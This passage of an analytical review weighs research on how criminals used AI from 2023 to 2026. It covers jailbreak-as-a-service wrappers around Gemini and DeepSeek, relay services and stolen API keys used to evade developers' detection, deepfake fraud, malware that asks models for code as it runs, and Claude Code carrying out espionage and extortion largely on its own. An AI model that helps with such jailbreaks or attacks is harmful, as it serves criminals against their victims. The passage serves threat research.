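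Sancho and Ciancaglini explain the missing internet access by saying that Google would have noticed a service that visited criminal websites. This is a guess. The chat page had a button for internet access that returned an error, so the feature may simply have been broken. But they are right that the more a seller adapts a wrapper to crime, the easier it becomes for the model's developer to recognise. The article mentions that Trend Micro sells a filter for this purpose.

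### The market at the end of 2025

In their fourth report, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a calmer market, in which new names still appeared, but no longer every week, and business had begun to concentrate among a few lasting sellers. Jailbreak-as-a-service remained the usual offering. They found no AI model that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own machines.

The early market was unstable. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained still worked, though 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up. But Ciancaglini and Sancho give no count of sellers for either period, and Xanthorox is the only chatbot seller they discuss at length. Google acted against Xanthorox's accounts, so it is a doubtful example of a lasting seller. It is also the only service they report examining in technical detail, so "no home-grown model" means only that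 they had not seen one.

After WormGPT ended, Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and FlowGPT chatbots using its name, and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. One website with a similar name was asking for investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the researchers doubted and were still looking into. According to an investigative post they cite, Xanthorox's operator started out in a failed partnership with one of the groups using the WormGPT name.

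Several security companies reported on KawaiiGPT in late November 2025. It is a free wrapper, available on GitHub, that passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. If it does roughly what Xanthorox did for $300 a month, paying customers are mostly buying convenience, upkeep of the jailbreak and a promise of privacy rather than the technology.

Ciancaglini and Sancho call all three of KawaiiGPT's suppliers commercial, but the companies behind DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 also publish their models for download. A seller with enough hardware could run a copy that the supplier couldn't switch off. The reason to keep renting is now the cost of that hardware more than a lack of capable models to download. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that none of the uncensored models on Hugging Face was as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini, but they published no test to support the comparison, and it needs regular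 rechecking as open models improve.

Google's evidence from 2026 still suggests that attackers rent models rather than build their own. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers struggled to develop custom models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini, and that there was a thriving black market in stolen API keys. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described both criminals and state-backed groups using commercial models through relay services and pools of accounts. Relays help hide who is using a model but leave traces in network data that developers can look for. The groups the May report names as examples are linked to China and are not ordinary criminals, so the report is better evidence of demand for strong commercial models than of what forum sellers offer.

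Google also has little view of people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because they need no account or API key and send Google no requests. If customers switched to such models, Google would see only that they had stopped using its service, and could not easily tell them from people who had moved to a competitor or given up. The purchases and technical tests can't measure such a shift either, because they cover only services that are for sale.

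## Whether criminal adoption really lagged

The 2023 study described what criminals said about AI but did not count how often they said it. Later that year, Sophos researchers looked at four forums: Exploit, XSS, BreachForums and Hack Forums. On two of them, they found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. AI was a minor subject there, but criminals had relied on cryptocurrency for years, so almost any new technology would seem minor by comparison. Sophos also had no figures for legitimate users to compare with.

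On Exploit and XSS, which attract more professional criminals, users mostly discussed what AI might do one day. Users of BreachForums and Hack Forums shared actual programs, such as keyloggers, which record what a victim types, but Sophos found none of them novel or sophisticated. Beginners often couldn't get past ChatGPT's refusals or understand the errors in its code. One beginner decided to write malware "with baby steps", starting with a script that saved an IP address to a text file. By the time of Sophos' later article *AI in the underground*, AI had become a prominent topic on criminal forums, though many claims about its use remained unproven.

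### The Cambridge study of forum threads

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) ran a much larger test in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". The search found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025, although words like "model" also appear in threads unrelated to AI. Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads and recorded their themes, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

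Sellers advertised new "Dark AI" products, the study's name for criminal LLMs, on most of the major forums until late 2024. Discussion of them had been falling since early that year. Most of it was requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the chatbots produced no usable code without expert help. Users turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but after late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Some switched to downloaded models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and much less capable.

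All this supports most of what Sancho and Ciancaglini reported in 2023. Criminals mainly used mainstream products, often discussed jailbreaks and got little from the specialized criminal chatbots. Those who could already program used AI to save time, much as they had used search engines and sites with sample code. Legitimate programmers did the same, so the study is more consistent with the original claim that criminals use AI as everyone else does than with the later claim that they lag.

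Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in 2023 that people could now start making malware without knowing how to code, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices were successfully using AI to learn skills or build working tools. Experienced forum users explained that someone who can't read code won't know which part has broken and will struggle even to ask ChatGPT for a repair. When one user described how to have the Chinese model DeepSeek disguise malware from Windows' antivirus program, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could go home after an hour. Beginners also had an easier option, because forums are full of ready-made scripts, some of them free.

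Hughes and colleagues' choice of threads strengthens this finding. A language model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it. Success stories from novices ought to have appeared in these threads. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, though, and the sample can't give reliable percentages for the forums as a whole.

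AI did change some criminal and semi-criminal businesses, mostly ones that already depended on volume. People who earn advertising money from low-quality websites used chatbots to write the text. One recommended scraping a directory of local doctors and having a chatbot turn the entries into sentences, so that search engines would not penalise hundreds of nearly empty pages. Others used AI to make social media bots seem more human, to write ebooks for sale or to keep up romance scams. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of copying and editing. The website owners also complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors.

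These spammers do not seem to have lagged. Threads about automated article writing peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the methods having matured. They attribute the decline in Dark AI threads to disappointment. Both interpretations may be right, since they come from reading the threads, but a drop in posts can mean either that criminals have adopted a tool or that they have given up on it. Sophos' counts have the same problem.

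The archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups, and people who profit from AI may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues respond that real gains would have produced a trade in tools, guides or services, and they found hardly any. This argument is good for things a criminal can package and sell, but weaker for mainstream coding assistants, which criminals can get directly from the companies that make them. When forum users asked for AI-driven bots, others generally told them to use legitimate companies' products.

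Google disagreed about 2025, writing that the market in illicit AI tools had matured and had "lowered the barrier to entry" for attackers with few skills or resources. It cited the range of tools on offer as evidence. Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had succeeded with such tools, which is a better test of the claim.

But their data end on 10 December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from their employer, Anthropic, as finding and exploiting software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic had not released it to the general public. If beginners could hand a whole task to a model like that, it would matter much less that they can't repair broken code.

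### Three rules about criminals

The May 2024 update from TrendAI sums up its economic argument for slow adoption in three rules: criminals want an easy life, they adopt a new tool only if it pays better than the old one, and they prefer gradual change to radical change because anything unfamiliar adds risk.

The rules fit the Cambridge findings well. A script that already works is better than a chatbot's program that needs debugging, whereas a spammer who publishes hundreds of pages benefits immediately from a machine that writes them. But the rules would fit almost any outcome, because whether criminals ignore a tool or rush to adopt it, anyone can attribute the choice afterwards to how much they stood to gain. Predicting the choice would require estimating the costs and returns in advance, which the update does not do.

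### Deepfakes and malware that queries AI

In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini expected their assessment "to be dated in three months' time". But they found their conclusions unchanged in May 2024, and most of those conclusions still match what Hughes and colleagues saw up to the end of 2025.

Sancho and Ciancaglini's forecast about deepfakes was less accurate. A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI imitates a real person's face or voice. They expected fake audio to take off "a lot sooner" than fake video. A voice was much easier to copy, while a completely convincing video took hours of professional work, and they knew of no criminal business that earned enough to pay for it. They cited an April 2023 survey by the security company Intel 471, which found no fully convincing video on sale at any price.

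By May 2024, TrendAI's researchers had found sellers charging from $10 for a deepfake image to $500 for a minute of deepfake video. Some used stolen identity documents to make pictures that would pass banks' and cryptocurrency exchanges' checks on new customers. The researchers still maintained in their update that video could not fool people who knew the impersonated person well, and that criminals therefore preferred audio for targeted attacks. Yet in February 2024 a finance worker had sent $25 million to fraudsters after a faked video conference. Sancho and Ciancaglini mentioned the case in July, when they also reported advertisements for software that swaps faces during live calls. By then they thought video deepfakes would do more damage than chatbots.

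Video therefore became useful to criminals sooner than the two researchers had expected, though they published no counts showing whether audio was still more common. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum user who sold content to people online under a false face. The user described answering ordinary messages in a cloned voice, sending doubters a faked photograph and only rarely making deepfake video calls, a routine that fits the original argument about cost.

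In July 2025, Trend Micro's *AI Generated Media Drives Real World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* quoted Sancho calling AI-generated media "a real business threat". The fourth report, on the situation at the end of 2025, describes scammers who clone a relative's voice from a few seconds of audio and fake a kidnapping over the phone. It also describes applicants who use false identities to get jobs at technology companies, including North Koreans working for their government. It gives no number of victims for either scheme.

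The fourth report also covers apps, often free, that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, which blackmailers use. This trade is older than the 2023 study. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 that offered such images at $1 each, but Sancho and Ciancaglini saw no meaningful discussion of image generators that August. They listed well-known products such as Stable Diffusion, and may have missed sellers who didn't name their software.

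Another development is malware that asks a language model for code while it is running. Ciancaglini and Sancho list five examples:

| Malware | What it asks a model to write | What is known about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Ransomware, or code for remote control of a computer | Found in September 2025, but probably written before November 2023 |
| LameHug | Code to find and steal files | Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state-backed group APT28 |
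| PromptLock | Ransomware | Matches a demonstration by New York University researchers |
| PromptFlux | Changes to its own code that help it avoid detection | Apparently still in development |
| QuietVault | Code to find more data worth stealing | No operator named |

These descriptions don't show an ordinary criminal gang making money from the technique. MalTerminal still casts some doubt on the 2023 study, because the malware relies on an OpenAI service that the company withdrew in November 2023. Someone was probably building malware around ChatGPT at about the time Sancho and Ciancaglini were reading the forums, and security researchers took almost two years to find it.

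In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware of this kind as "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted that it would become mainstream, partly because it stops working if its API key is revoked. Malware that brings its own model avoids this problem but has to download a very large file, 11 gigabytes in PromptLock's case, which victims are likely to notice. Chatbot answers also vary, so if a hundred infected computers ask for the same attack program, some will get code that doesn't run. Better models will reduce these failures, but not the dependence on a revocable key.

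### What AI companies have recorded

TrendAI's researchers also predicted in May 2024 that truly disruptive AI attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months, or until between May 2025 and May 2026 at the earliest. Forum posts are poor evidence for testing this prediction, but the companies that run the models can see at least some attackers' requests.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had done. Most of the accounts (560) had used Anthropic's model Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

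Even so, 560 accounts at one company suggest far more malware development than the forum threads do, and the two studies overlap by nine months. Part of the difference is probably work that people didn't discuss on the forums. Different definitions may explain another part, because Guru and colleagues count automated account management and evading a method that websites use to recognise visitors' browsers as malware development. Those sound much like the bot and spam work that Hughes and colleagues found.

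The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They selected accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

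They also conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled. If so, the 2023 claim about a lower skill barrier may have been early rather than wrong. They found only a weak correlation (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score. Less skilled attackers could evidently score highly, but this does not show that they broke into networks they could not have entered without AI.

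The totals combine criminals with state-backed groups. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure. The group had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out much of the attack by itself. Anthropic linked the campaign to China. Ciancaglini and Sancho also discuss it, and warn against drawing conclusions from it about ordinary criminals, who have less money and usually take whatever opportunities come up.

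But an ordinary extortionist has done something similar. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* contrasts the Cambridge findings with an August 2025 report from Anthropic that Claude Code was the main tool in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. This one campaign doesn't show that such attacks are common, but it does show that a serious one can take place while discussion on the public forums is mostly about spam and jailbreaks.

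Google's reports from 2026 describe faster change. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a post by a member of the group, says the group had for the first time caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

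In September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported on attackers who used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The attackers broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to run AI workloads. Stolen computing power like this could remove one of criminals' main reasons for renting models instead of running their own.

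In its latest report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems in which several agents work together. Google also has a commercial interest here, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, promotes its own AI defence product. Google's term "threat actors" covers both spies and criminals. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, likewise reports growing automation among both groups combined.

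The 12-to-24-month forecast was right that disruption would not come early, since Hughes and colleagues found no major disruption of the underground even at the end of 2025. Whether it had arrived by May 2026 depends on the meaning of "disruptive" and "widespread", which TrendAI's researchers did not define. The zero-day case became public in the last month of the period, but it is only one case.

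### Incremental change or VibeCrime

Ciancaglini and Sancho predicted that changes in criminal AI in 2026 would be "incremental", "not apocalyptic". They expected more reliable jailbreak services, cheaper and better deepfakes, and more experiments with malware that queries AI. Agents that carry out a mass theft in six hours go well beyond that forecast. It could still be right about most of the underground if such attacks remain rare among ordinary criminals.

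Hilt and McArdle, their colleagues at Trend Micro, made a more dramatic forecast in *VibeCrime*. Criminals now buy malware, stolen data and other services from separate sellers and combine them themselves. Hilt and McArdle expect AI agents to take over that work, first by speeding up existing crimes, then through marketplaces for criminal agents, and eventually through criminal enterprises that can run without their creators. They also expect AI to make some unprofitable frauds profitable, because it can hold millions of conversations with potential victims at once.

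The security researchers built two demonstrations to show that this is feasible. One sorts through data stolen in a ransomware attack, picks out valuable victims and writes extortion emails to their executives. The other finds exposed security cameras, reads car number plates, looks up the owners in leaked data and sends them fake parking notices. Both show what a criminal could build, but the researchers didn't need to make money from them.

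Hilt and McArdle base their forecast on the same three rules that TrendAI's researchers used to explain why criminal adoption was slow. They argue that criminals hold back until a new technology satisfies all three rules at once, then adopt it in a rush, which they call a "nexus event". They cite cryptocurrency, which transformed ransomware, as a precedent. They think ransomware's falling success rate has made another rush likely, and that it will start once a leading gang shows that agents are profitable.

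Hilt and McArdle think most criminals are still trying out simple uses of AI, and that the big change is still to come. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that criminal misuse has already moved "from experimentation to industrialization", and expect steady improvement from there. We can't use the three rules to decide which forecast is right without evidence of how much agents cost criminals and how much they bring in. Google's autumn reports fit Hilt and McArdle's account of the technology better than they fit "incremental" improvement, but a few striking attacks don't yet show that criminals are rushing to adopt it. Ciancaglini and Sancho's prediction is for a particular year, but Hilt and McArdle set no date for the nexus event, so a quiet 2026 would not prove them wrong.
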